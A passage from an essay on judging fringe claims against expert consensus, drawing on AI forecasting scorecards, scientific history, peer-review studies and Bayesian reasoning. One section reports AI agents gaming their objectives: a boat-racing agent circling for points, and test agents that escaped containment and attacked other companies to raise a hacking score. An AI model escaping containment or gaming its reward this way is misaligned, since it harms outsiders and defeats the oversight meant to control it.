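The claim about speed has held up well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a system can complete with a given reliability. It calls this the system's time horizon, and measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need. In May 2026 METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% reliability for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the previous best, from less than three weeks earlier, as an hour and a half.

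Several AI systems achieved perfect scores at the 2026 mathematics Olympiad. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post by the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra, reports that AI agents had recently settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, with proofs or counterexamples verified by formal proof-checking software. As of August, Cotra knew of no AI that had organised a 100-guest wedding from start to finish, and thought that agents' poor reliability and judgement would hurt them badly on a project that size.

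Most forecasters outside the AI-risk community expected slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in various risks, and asked them among other things about four tests of AI:

| Test | Superforecasters' chance of what happened | Specialists' chance |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
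| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Multiplying the ratios in the four rows gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists' view. That overstates the difference, because all four results depend on the same general advance in language models. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions, which included ones on weapons and climate technology. Both overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in machines that capture carbon dioxide, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

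Later surveys show the same error about AI. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how well the best AI would do on a set of very hard programming problems. The median answer was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

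That example is weaker than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had solved at most one each and three between them. So five years of expected progress amounted to about three extra problems. METR's figures are better evidence. In spring 2026, experts on the same panel gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year. Mythos came within about twenty minutes of that before the survey closed.

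### Forecasters who expected more

People who worried about AI made forecasts too, and their errors were more varied. The most ambitious forecast was *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes superintelligent. The group later scored its predictions for 2025 by comparing the actual pace of change with the pace it had predicted. A gain that was predicted to take twelve months but took eighteen would score 67%.

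The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the scenario's predictions an overall score of about 65%. In the scenario, the best AI could fix 85% of the problems in a well-known test of software repair by mid-2025. The real figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, but its revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a forecast of $18 billion. The group judged that most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025, such as coding agents that worked well but unreliably, had come true on time.

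By the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%. Part of the rise comes from a change in method, because the group had dropped some older predictions, including those about test scores in mid-2025. The group also admitted that the scenario was clearly wrong to have China merge its AI projects and give them strong state support in mid-2026, since it saw no sign of this.

*AI 2027* overestimated the pace of AI progress, but by much less than most forecasters had underestimated it. Being wrong by a third about the speed of change is a good result for such an extreme scenario. It is less impressive for anyone who needs the date, since a small error in speed becomes an error of years in a longer-range forecast.

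A broader comparison comes from a survey in which some 420 people made predictions about 2025. Most were fairly new to AI and more worried about it than the public. Half expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened:

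| Question | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
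| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted AI's scores on tests of ability well, and much better than the superforecasters had three years earlier. But they were looking only one year ahead, and about two-thirds of them had a hint because they answered after OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored 24% on FrontierMath. They also badly underestimated AI revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

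The survey gives little support to the idea that the most alarmed people make the best forecasts. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected them later, though the difference could easily be chance. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, came 41st out of 413, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. He did well, but many people with less dramatic views beat him.

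Matthews singles out Cotra and Peter Wildeford, a forecaster with a strong record, and calls their predictions for 2025 "very, very accurate". Cotra came third in the survey and Wildeford fourteenth. Cotra was more critical of her own performance. She had been somewhat too optimistic about nearly every test except FrontierMath, and said she "completely bombed" the revenue question, forecasting about $17 billion when the actual figure was $30.5 billion. Part of that error may come from the survey's starting figure, which was probably too low. A ranking is also weaker evidence of accuracy than a score, because someone comes third even if all the forecasts are poor.

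Her longer record includes a large error in the other direction. In 2020 she built an influential model of when transformative AI would arrive. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's later verdict that she foresaw the growth in spending and computing power quite well, but assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true rate was about 200%. That error alone was enough to make the model's forecast too late. She had taken the 30% figure mainly from a study of an older, easier task, on which progress had slowed.

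In January 2026 Cotra published ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by December. She gave AI an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks, and a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. By August she judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She had AI models do much of the scoring, and warned that tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI.

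Matthews is also too generous to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted human-level AI by 2027. Matthews says most of its predictions turned out right, and notes that investment in AI infrastructure was on course to exceed the $520 billion the essay predicted for 2026. A forum post that borrows the essay's title, *Situational Awareness* (2026), graded eight of its main predictions after two years. Three were on track, and the prediction that freely available models would fade was clearly wrong. Two were still open, and it was too early to grade the other two.

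Other believers made far worse forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human by 2025. Another enthusiast gave a 60% chance that an AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open question in mathematics, that year. A third offered to bet up to $100,000 that an AI would be able to prove theorems as well as he could. The post marks the first forecast as mostly false and the other two as false. Anyone who trusts "the AI people" as a group should count these forecasts in the group's record.

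Together, the scorecards show that the people who expected fast progress were more accurate than the experts and superforecasters who didn't. The scorecards are much weaker evidence that any one forecaster can predict timing to the year.

### Acting against developers' intentions

The second claim was largely theoretical in 2015. Its supporters argued that a system pursuing a goal single-mindedly may reach it by means its makers never wanted. Early examples were harmless. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent it had trained to play a boat-racing game. The agent earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it went round in circles hitting the same few targets and never finished the race.

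The example from July 2026 was harmful. OpenAI revealed that agents it was testing had broken out of the closed system meant to contain them, got onto the internet and attacked other companies, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents did this on their own initiative, to get a higher score on a test of hacking ability. Like the boat, they found a way to raise a score that the task's designers had not intended.

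Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and said it had forced the company to pause training. He later said that the world may have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. His reaction is better evidence than a signature on a letter, because pausing costs a company money and sets it back against its rivals. OpenAI is unlikely to have paused if its staff had thought the incident trivial.

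The incident confirms a modest version of the claim, that capable systems can break rules their developers meant them to follow and do real harm to outsiders. A sceptic can fairly reply that OpenAI was testing the agents on hacking, so it is unsurprising that they hacked. Faulty containment and a badly designed test explain much of what happened.

A stronger claim is that AI systems will develop lasting aims of their own, hide them, and resist correction. The July incident is weaker evidence for this claim. Suppose such a break-in was 60% likely by 2026 if systems are developing aims of this kind, and 30% likely if they only optimize the score they are given. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so someone who gave the claim a 20% chance before the incident should raise that to 33%.

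The scorecards can't help much here. In its scenario for late 2025, the AI Futures Project expected that ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a Google chatbot telling a user to die. The group now lists a possible counterexample from 2025, when Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", although users had partly provoked it. One commenter on LessWrong complained that until something goes wrong, nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned (that it reliably does what its developers intend). Answers on a mathematics test can be checked, but a well-behaved model might be safe or might just not have met the situation in which it would misbehave.

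### Catastrophe

Nobody has tested the third claim. No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale that Yudkowsky or the signatories of the 2023 statement had in mind, and none has come close enough to show whether people could have stopped it.

The success of the first two claims still matters, because the third depends on them. Imagine someone in 2015 who gave a 50% chance to AI becoming powerful quickly, a 40% chance to such systems seriously defying their developers, and a 10% chance to this ending in catastrophe:

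50% × 40% × 10% = 2%

Once that person accepts the first claim, the total rises to 4%. If they also accept the second, it rises to 10%. Accepting the second because of one break-in would be hasty, since the defiance that matters for catastrophe is probably more ambitious. Even if they did accept it, the total could not go above 10% without new evidence about the last step. Two people can therefore agree about everything that has happened since 2015 and still disagree almost completely about the danger. Someone who had put the last step at 1% would end with a total of 1%, while someone who had put it at 90% would end with 90%.

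The July incident is evidence both for and against the last step. It showed that containment can fail at one of the best-funded companies in the world. But it also led that company to pause, and a week later hundreds of people in the industry asked for better ways to slow or stop AI. People have a better chance of responding in time if there are many such warnings before AI systems become dangerous. But the response to a clumsy system is weak evidence that people would respond in time if the most capable systems gave no warning.

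The absence of a catastrophe so far does not refute the worry either. In January 2026 Cotra gave a 0.5% chance that by the end of the year AI systems would escape all human control, to the point that even the US military could not regain it. If she is right, the chance of a year without such an event is 99.5%, compared with 100% if the event is impossible. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.995, and a year without the event should change hardly anyone's mind. Only forecasters who expected disaster very soon lose much credibility when it doesn't happen.

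The Forecasting Research Institute used its 2022 tournament to look for indirect evidence about the long-term danger in the views of the best forecasters. It compared people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with the probabilities they gave various catastrophes by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter were not noticeably more or less worried than the least accurate. The next questions resolve in 2030, when the institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views about extinction.

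## What the cases have in common and where they differ

This table compares nine of the claims discussed so far. The last column gives the harm from being wrong, whether people rejected a true claim or acted on a false one.

| Claim | Who dismissed it | Missing evidence | What settled it | Time taken | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continents move | Most geologists, above all in North America | Magnetic surveys of the ocean floor | Mirrored stripes, by 1966 | About 55 years | Fieldwork that nobody did |
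| Birds sense magnetism | Zoologists | Any response to a magnet | Robins in electric coils, 1966 | Over 100 years | Probably small |
| A bacterium causes ulcers | Stomach specialists | Year-long treatment trials | Relapse trials, 1988–93 | About 10 years | Perhaps a few years of avoidable ulcers |
| AI would improve fast | Most forecasters | Capable systems | Test results up to 2025 | About 10 years | Less time to prepare |
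| Cold fusion | Most physicists | Heat that other laboratories could reproduce | Failed replications, though not completely | Under a year for most | About $30 million in later tests |
| HIV is harmless | Most AIDS researchers | Death rates of similar people with and without HIV | British haemophilia figures, 1995 | 8 years | Over 330,000 deaths in South Africa |
| Ivermectin greatly helps Covid-19 patients | Health agencies | Large randomised trials | Three such trials, 2022–24 | 2 to 4 years | Unknown |
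| Some UFOs are alien | Most scientists | Wreckage or data that anyone can check | Nothing yet | Over 75 years so far | Unknown |
| Molecular assemblers by 2010 | Smalley and other chemists | A working machine | The date passed | About 10 years | Probably small |

Most of the disputes that have ended did so when someone obtained a particular kind of evidence, and argument alone settled none of them. How long they took to end depended largely on how hard that evidence was to get.

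The harm varies even more than the delays. In these cases, a government that acted on a claim specialists had rejected did far more harm than any specialists who rejected a true one. A different choice of cases could reverse this. Gradowski blames the hostility to Semmelweis's theory of childbed fever for decades of deadly infections that handwashing might have prevented.

### Why the table gives no base rate

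Four of the nine claims (44%) turned out to be right. We can't use that figure to estimate how likely the next fringe claim is to be true, because the nine are not a random sample. Suppose experts ridicule 1,000 claims, of which ten are true. Historians remember eight of the true ones, which are now in textbooks, but only ten of the 990 false ones. Eight of the eighteen remembered claims are then true, which is also 44%, although only 1% of all the ridiculed claims are.

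People forget even famous failures. In 1950 the Harvard astronomer Harlow Shapley protested to Macmillan about its plan to publish *Worlds in Collision*, in which the psychoanalyst Immanuel Velikovsky claimed, among other things, that the sun had once stood still in the sky. Shapley called this "the most arrant nonsense of my experience". Gradowski remarks that few academics under fifty will have heard of the book. If a theory this prominent can fade in two generations, the many that publishers simply rejected have left almost no trace.

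It is also unclear how to count cases. Gradowski lists seventeen authors who suggested some movement of the continents before Wegener, starting in 1596. A historian could record continental drift as one success, or as eighteen proposals of which seventeen were not accepted.

The label "fringe" is also a problem because people often apply it in hindsight. Once a claim is accepted, its supporters have a reason to emphasize how much others ridiculed it. The bacterial explanation of ulcers is a standard example of a ridiculed truth, but specialists spent about a decade testing it and then accepted it, as they do with many ordinary hypotheses. Many other ordinary hypotheses fail after colleagues dismiss them just as firmly, but people don't add them to lists of fringe theories.

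### Failure from neglect and failure in a test

Gradowski argues that the failure of fringe theories proves little while scientists refuse to work on them. Likelihood ratios show that she is right about claims that are unlikely to be tested. Suppose a claim has only a 5% chance of ever getting a proper test, and the test would detect a real effect 98% of the time. Even if the claim is true, there is about a 95% chance that nobody will confirm it. A lack of confirmation therefore barely counts against it, and someone who first gave the claim a 1% chance of being true should lower that only to about 0.95%. But if somebody runs the test and finds nothing, the 1% should drop to about 0.02%.

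Her argument fits Lykoudis's ulcer treatment, which nobody put through a trial, and the milky seas, whose satellite images sat unexamined for years.

The argument from past reversals doesn't support claims that failed a good test, such as excess heat from nickel powder, Duesberg's theory of AIDS and a large benefit from ivermectin in treating COVID-19.

She also worries that some investigators set out to debunk a claim and test it clumsily or in bad faith. Her example is the investigation of Jacques Benveniste, who claimed that water retains a memory of substances once dissolved in it. That is a fair reason to ask who ran a test and whether its design could have produced a positive result. Even honest investigators can get the design wrong, as when they tested for magnetic navigation in pigeons that could see the sun and so had no need of a magnetic compass.

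But even where Gradowski is right, she has shown only that failure should not lower our credence in a neglected claim by much. If that credence started at one in a thousand, the claim is still very probably false.

### What leading medical journals turned down

The closest thing to a count comes from research on journals, where rejected work can be followed. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014) traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. The three journals published 62 of them. Other journals later published 757, and the remaining 189 disappeared or changed beyond recognition.

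The editors and reviewers generally judged well, in that papers with better reviews later received more citations. But they rejected all fourteen of the papers that were later cited most, including twelve that the editors never sent out for review.

The journals rejected all fourteen, but they also rejected 92% of the 819 manuscripts that eventually appeared somewhere. If the editors had picked their 62 papers at random, they would have included one of the fourteen on average, and would have had about one chance in three of missing them all. The result therefore gives no sign of special hostility to outstanding work. It does suggest that the editors were no better than chance at recognising the very best papers, even though the papers they accepted gained extra citations from appearing in a famous journal. Fiona Godlee, who then edited the *British Medical Journal*, added that an editor may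 reject an excellent paper simply because it doesn't suit the journal's readers.

Editors did better in a larger survey. Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, asked ecologists where they had submitted their published papers, and received usable answers on 10,580 manuscripts. Editors were only 23% as likely to reject a future high-impact paper without review as an ordinary one, and 41% as likely to reject it after review. Only 3.8% of rejected papers ended up with more citations than the median article in the journal that had rejected them. That last figure probably makes the editors' judgment look better than it was, since 78% of rejected papers moved to a less prominent journal, where fewer people would see them. The survey also left out every manuscript that was never published, and three-quarters of the ecologists contacted did not reply.

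David Card and Stefano DellaVigna found a similar pattern at economics journals, where reviewers' scores predicted later citations even among rejected papers. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes their research.

Editors don't seem to dislike novelty itself. The University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don’t show bias against novelty* (2022) reports on more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in biology and physics. Editors were more likely to accept the more novel manuscripts, even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic about less novel ones. But the reviewers saw only finished projects. Funders and colleagues may already have discouraged the strangest ideas, and a researcher who expects a hostile reception may never write the paper.

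### Resistance to work that later won a Nobel Prize

The physicist Juan Miguel Campanario started instead with discoveries that are now widely admired. For *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (2009), he searched the autobiographies, lectures and interviews of Nobel laureates in science. He found 24 who had trouble getting prize-related work past editors or referees, and 19 whose discoveries had met scepticism from other scientists.

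One of his best examples is a grant application rather than a paper. In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health for money to test whether he could alter a chosen gene in mammalian cells. The reviewers refused because they thought the new DNA had a "vanishingly small" chance of pairing with the matching sequence in the cell. He did the work anyway, and when he applied again in 1984, the same panel began its reply, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice."

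Other examples involve much less resistance. In 1937 Hans Krebs sent *Nature* his account of the citric acid cycle, the series of reactions by which cells extract energy from food. The editor declined it because he had enough letters to fill the journal for seven or eight weeks, but offered to hold it until there was room. Krebs sent it to another journal, which printed it within two months. Macfarlane Burnet's paper on antibodies lacked experimental support when it was rejected, and he then gathered more. Campanario accepts that some of the rejections were justified, though he thinks most of his examples show genuine resistance.

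He also warns that his sample was not systematic, so nobody can generalise from it. By then more than 500 people had won a Nobel Prize in science, and those who met no resistance had little reason to write about it. Even a complete survey would measure only how often great discoveries meet resistance, and we could not work out from that what share of resisted claims are great discoveries.

Nearly all the people in the journal studies and the Nobel stories were trained researchers using methods their colleagues accepted, and most of them soon published somewhere else. Editors often doubted the importance of their work rather than its truth. *Science* turned down an early report by Kary Mullis on the polymerase chain reaction, now the standard way of copying DNA, apparently because the editors thought it belonged in a lesser journal. Citations are also a poor measure of truth, since scientists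 tend to cite papers about useful methods most. These studies are good evidence that experts misjudge unusual work within their own fields, but we can't use them to estimate how many fringe claims, such as those about telepathy or perpetual motion, are true.

### Heuristics That Almost Always Work

An editor at a very selective journal could reject every manuscript unread and still match the journal's eventual decision more than nine times in ten. *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes this kind of success. In it, a security guard at a pillow shop assumes that every noise he hears is the wind, and he is right 99.9% of the time. But the shop could replace him with a rock that had "there are no robbers" written on it. The owner hired him for the one time in a thousand when the noise is a robber, and he will assume that noise is the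 wind too.

An answer that never varies has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Such an answer can be right almost every time without giving the listener any reason to change their mind.

Alexander's main worry is that listeners will become more confident even when experts give them no new evidence. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that a strange claim is false, asks several experts, and becomes 99.999% sure because they all agree with him. This could be reasonable if the experts had looked into the claim. If they only applied the rule that strange claims are false, they just repeated his starting assumption, and he should have stayed at 99.9%. So a thousand physicists who reject a paper because they assume papers of that kind are always wrong should count for no more than the rule they all used.

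In another of his stories, a volcano has a one in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of the queen's advisers study the lava and occasionally say that it looks odd. Others have secretly decided always to say that the volcano won't erupt. Honest advisers lose some standing with each false alarm, and when the volcano erupts after five centuries, only the others are left to advise her. This is plausible because the chance of 500 years without an eruption is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, so the advisers who never looked are more likely than not to have a perfect record.

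Zvi Mowshowitz's *Rock is Strong*, a reply to Alexander, doubts that such people would really come out ahead. Alexander had imagined a futurist who always predicts that nothing will change and gets the best Brier score, a common measure that averages the squared gap between each forecast and what happened, so that lower is better. Mowshowitz thinks the score would "explode" the first time something did change. If one event in 1,000 happens, then:

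- someone who says 0% every time scores 0.001
- someone who says 0.1% every time scores 0.000999
- someone who picks out two suspicious cases, says 50% for each, says 0% for the rest and is right about one of the two scores 0.0005

The score would not become extremely large, and a blanket "never" would score almost the same as a sensible base rate. But a forecaster who can find the exceptions would score better, so the stubborn futurist does best only if nobody else has any skill.

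Mowshowitz's better point is that the rule is more reliable for some kinds of claim than for others. "Your perpetual motion machine does not work" is always right, but "Your ridiculous-sounding idea is wrong" is right less often, and how much less depends on what the person applying it finds ridiculous. He doubts that a sceptic who dismissed every unconventional Covid-19 treatment early in the pandemic would have been right even 98% of the time, since none of those treatments was physically impossible. A sceptic with an excellent record on telepathy and Bigfoot therefore shouldn't assume they will be as accurate about drugs.

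### When a test is worth its price

Gradowski doubts that anyone can yet weigh the costs and benefits of tolerance in general, but thinks it might be possible, roughly, for a single theory. Take an imaginary claim that a cheap existing drug cures a common illness, and give it these values:

- **Probability:** there is a 1% chance that the drug works.
- **Benefit:** if it works, using it is worth $100 million.
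- **Cost of acting:** switching patients to it costs $5 million whether it works or not.
- **Price of a trial:** $200,000.
- **Accuracy:** the trial comes out positive 90% of the time if the drug works and 5% of the time if it doesn't.

Without a trial, doctors should leave the drug alone, because 1% of $100 million is only $1 million and switching costs $5 million. With a trial, they can switch only if the result is positive. The chance of a correct positive is 1% × 90% = 0.9%, and the chance of a false one is 99% × 5% = 4.95%. Before paying for the trial, the expected gain is:

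0.9% × $100 million − (0.9% + 4.95%) × $5 million = $607,500

The trial has an average net gain of $407,500, so it is clearly worth running even though the person paying for it is 99% sure that the drug is useless. A positive result would still leave only a 15% chance that the drug works, so doctors would want a second trial before switching any patients to it. Two positive trials would raise the chance to 77%.

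The answer depends heavily on the starting credence and on how often the trial gives a false positive. This table gives the most that anyone should pay for a single trial:

| Starting credence | 5% false positives | 0.5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $607,500 | $830,250 |
| 0.1% | nothing | $60,525 |
| 0.01% | nothing | nothing |

"Nothing" appears in the table where even a positive result would leave the credence below 2%. Switching makes sense only above 5%, so the trial could not change what anyone does. If the credence starts at 1% and the first trial is negative, it falls to about 0.1%, and a second trial of the same quality is worth nothing. To justify another trial, supporters of the drug would need to offer a more accurate test or new evidence.

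### Why not test everything?

Even if one trial is worth so much, a rich society should be selective about which claims it tests, because claims are easy to invent and most have nowhere near a 1% chance of being right. Ten thousand drug trials at $200,000 each would cost $2 billion. The money would be well spent if each drug had a 1% chance of working. But if only one of the 10,000 worked, the trials would produce about one correct positive and 500 false ones, and doctors would have to spend more money telling them apart.

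The probabilities of mutually exclusive claims also can't add up to more than 100%. If 500 people each propose a different sole cause for one disease, the average proposal has at most a 0.2% chance of being right. And if anyone who promises a $100 million benefit can get a free trial, more people will make such promises, which lowers the average further.

False alarms can do harm as well as cost money. Another of Alexander's characters, a family doctor, tells every patient to take two aspirin and misses two or three serious illnesses in her career. Mowshowitz estimates that she might see 160,000 patients in forty years. If she missed three cancers and one was beyond help, thorough testing would have saved two lives, or one for every 80,000 patients. With a 5% false positive rate, 4,000 healthy people would receive alarming results for each life saved, and some of them would have operations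 they didn't need. The doctor may be right to test very few people, though she should still examine those with worrying symptoms.

Gradowski answers the complaint that tolerance wastes resources by arguing that fringe researchers mostly pay for their own work and that scientists would save effort if they stopped trying to shame them. She is right about leaving people alone, which takes few resources. But her argument doesn't apply to asking a laboratory or a hospital for a trial, because someone has to decide which claims to test first.

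### Marks of a promising claim

Evidence that grows stronger as instruments and methods improve is a useful sign that a fringe claim is right. Magnetic surveys of the sea floor turned continental drift from a suggestive pattern into a measurable process, and the electron microscope showed that the Golgi body was real. The evidence for failed claims has mostly weakened. The excess heat from nickel powder disappeared under careful measurement, and ivermectin's apparent benefit shrank as the trials got larger and better.

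In a passage Gradowski quotes, the physicist Robert Park made a similar complaint about flying saucers and the Loch Ness monster: "the evidence never gets any stronger". She answers that a theory can stay on the fringe for decades and then succeed. Both can be right, because how people looked for evidence matters more than how many years passed. The evidence for milky seas hardly improved in the twentieth century because nobody looked at the images. The sensors used to observe UFOs, however, have become much better, and many of the reported objects turned out to be satellites.

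A claim is also stronger when separate kinds of evidence support it, especially if they could not share the same mistake. By 1930 fossils, rock formations and traces of glaciers all suggested that the southern continents had once been joined. The case for the ulcer bacterium combined tissue samples, a deliberate infection and trials in several countries. By contrast, nearly all the early support for cold fusion came from heat measurements, which shared several weaknesses. Dozens of ivermectin studies seemed to agree, but many had similar faults.

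A prediction counts most when it would probably fail if the claim were false. The prediction of mirrored magnetic stripes on the sea floor was risky in this way, and it came true. Fleischmann and Pons's claim implied large numbers of neutrons that never appeared, and supporters then proposed a reaction that wouldn't produce them. Changing a theory after a failure can be reasonable, but the new version gains no support until it correctly predicts something else.

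None of these signs is reliable. By 1960, tests of the magnetic sense of birds had failed for decades and no independent evidence supported it, yet it was real. Wegener's most precise prediction, the speed of Greenland, was wrong by a factor of hundreds. Gradowski objects to the whole exercise, arguing that people call a theory "promising" only after it has succeeded, and that a theory which seems promising attracts the work it needs. Her objection is strongest against the first sign, because instruments can't improve the evidence for a claim until someone uses them to test it. But anyone could have counted the independent lines of evidence for drift in 1930, or asked what cold fusion predicted in April 1989. Even though the signs are fallible, they can help researchers decide which claims to test first.

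### Outsiders

Nearly all the successful fringe theories that Gradowski has studied began with someone who worked outside the relevant field or had no institutional affiliation. Wegener was a meteorologist. Franck Goddio, who found the lost Egyptian city of Heracleion at the bottom of a bay, had trained as a mathematician and advised the United Nations on economics. These successes alone don't show that outsiders deserve extra credence, because we would also need to know how often outsiders are wrong.

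A proposer's being an outsider is little evidence for or against a fringe theory, because failed fringe theories also come mostly from outsiders. Gradowski's definition makes this likely, since it counts a proposer's lack of relevant training as one mark of a fringe theory. Suppose 90% of successful theories and 95% of failed ones came from outsiders. Learning that a proposer is an outsider would then have a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 95, or about 0.95, and should hardly change anyone's mind about the theory.

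Some of the successes also owed a lot to people inside the field. Merkel was a professor of zoology when he and his student tested the robins, and Vine and Matthews were professional geophysicists. But distinguished insiders can also be badly wrong. Fleischmann was a leading electrochemist, and Duesberg was an authority on the family of viruses that includes HIV. Their standing was a good reason to give their claims a quick hearing in the late 1980s, but it hardly mattered once others had data.

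## Deferring to experts or trusting one's own judgement

Few people can test cold fusion or study HIV for themselves, so most have to decide whose judgement to trust. Advice to be humble can have opposite effects on that decision. People who doubt their own judgement will defer to the mainstream and reject nearly every fringe claim, but those who doubt the mainstream because experts have been wrong before will give fringe claims more of a chance. Mbeki was asking others to doubt the experts when he compared AIDS dissidents to persecuted heretics, while the scientists who signed the Durban Declaration wanted him to doubt his own judgement.

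Past reversals are a reason to doubt both experts and one's own judgement. People who had studied a subject for years were sometimes confident and wrong, as Wegener's critics were about continental drift, but an amateur who disagrees with experts is just as fallible and usually knows less.

### The case for strong modesty

Epistemic modesty is the view that a person's credence should mostly follow the credences of peers and experts rather than their own reading of the arguments. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues for a strong version, in which a person's own conviction should count for no more than that of any one epistemic peer (someone equally well placed to judge the question) and for less than that of someone better placed.

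Lewis's argument treats people as imperfect measuring instruments. If 100 thermometers are each off by an independent random amount, their average will typically be off by only a tenth as much as a single reading. Giving one thermometer extra weight because one happens to own it would not improve that average. Experts are better instruments. Lewis compares a layperson to a sundial and a specialist to an atomic clock, since looking at the sundial adds almost nothing once someone has read the clock.

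Lewis wants people to aim for an idealised consensus, which is what everyone would believe if they had all the relevant information and no biases. They can estimate it by looking at how opinion varies with knowledge and ability, and by allowing for people who copied their views from each other. In practice, this means believing the experts when they agree and having little confidence in any answer when they don't. Lewis puts the chance that cold fusion has ever happened at about one in 100,000, largely because scientists widely reject it.

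People who reject a consensus usually have an explanation for the experts' mistake, such as ideology or bad incentives. Lewis asks them, "How are you better?" If political bias distorts economics, it probably distorts amateur economics too, and the professionals still know more. Someone who thinks they have found an argument that the experts overlooked should predict what the experts would believe after reading it. Lewis credits Pablo Stafforini with a way to test such predictions that, unlike the UFO bets, could be settled in weeks. A contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's case, and the sceptic pays the fee only if the expert changes their mind.

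Lewis concedes that modest people will be late to accept a heresy that turns out to be true, but he thinks false heresies are more common. Even the most admired contrarians seem to him to be wrong more often than not, though they do better than chance. He didn't count cases, but this is what we would expect if true heresies are rare. If one fringe claim in 100 is true, a contrarian whose favoured claims are twenty times as likely to be true as the average one will still be wrong about 80% of them. Such a contrarian could help researchers choose which claims to test, but their endorsement wouldn't be enough reason to believe a claim.

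### When equals disagree

Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one calculates that each person owes £43 while the other calculates £45. Neither has a reason to favour their own answer except that it is their own. The philosopher Adam Elga argued that each should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own, which he called the equal-weight view.

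Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, defends the broader principle that rational confidence should reflect evidence of one's own fallibility. He borrows Elga's example of people who are short of oxygen and make many mistakes while feeling perfectly clear-headed. Someone who finishes a calculation and then learns that the room is low on oxygen should trust the answer less, even though the calculation hasn't changed. Disagreement can be similar evidence of error. A 2020 survey of philosophers suggests that two picked at random will probably disagree on about half of 100 questions. A philosopher who trusted all their own answers would have to believe they were extremely lucky or exceptionally talented.

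The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that the equal-weight view leaves out the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 20%. One person weighs it correctly and says 20%, but an equally able colleague makes a mistake and says 80%. On the equal-weight view both should move to 50%, so the person who reasoned well has to move as far as the one who reasoned badly. If both instead made mistakes and said 70% and 90%, they would settle on 80%, but their agreement would not make that credence reasonable. Kelly thinks they should treat their disagreement as one more piece of evidence, alongside the original evidence.

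He is right that agreement can't turn a bad inference into a good one, but the person who reasoned well often can't tell that they did. The objection is most useful when people can check the evidence again. The two friends can add up the bill on paper, and anyone who could read the British haemophilia figures in 1995 had no need to move halfway towards Duesberg's view.

### How to combine 80%, 20% and 20%

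Suppose a person gives a claim 80% and learns that two equal peers give it 20%. The plain average is:

(80% + 20% + 20%) ÷ 3 = 40%

Another method is to average the logarithms of the odds. For three people this is the same as multiplying their odds together and taking the cube root. Odds of 4 to 1 correspond to 80%, and odds of 1 to 4 to 20%, so:

∛(4 × ¼ × ¼) ≈ 0.63

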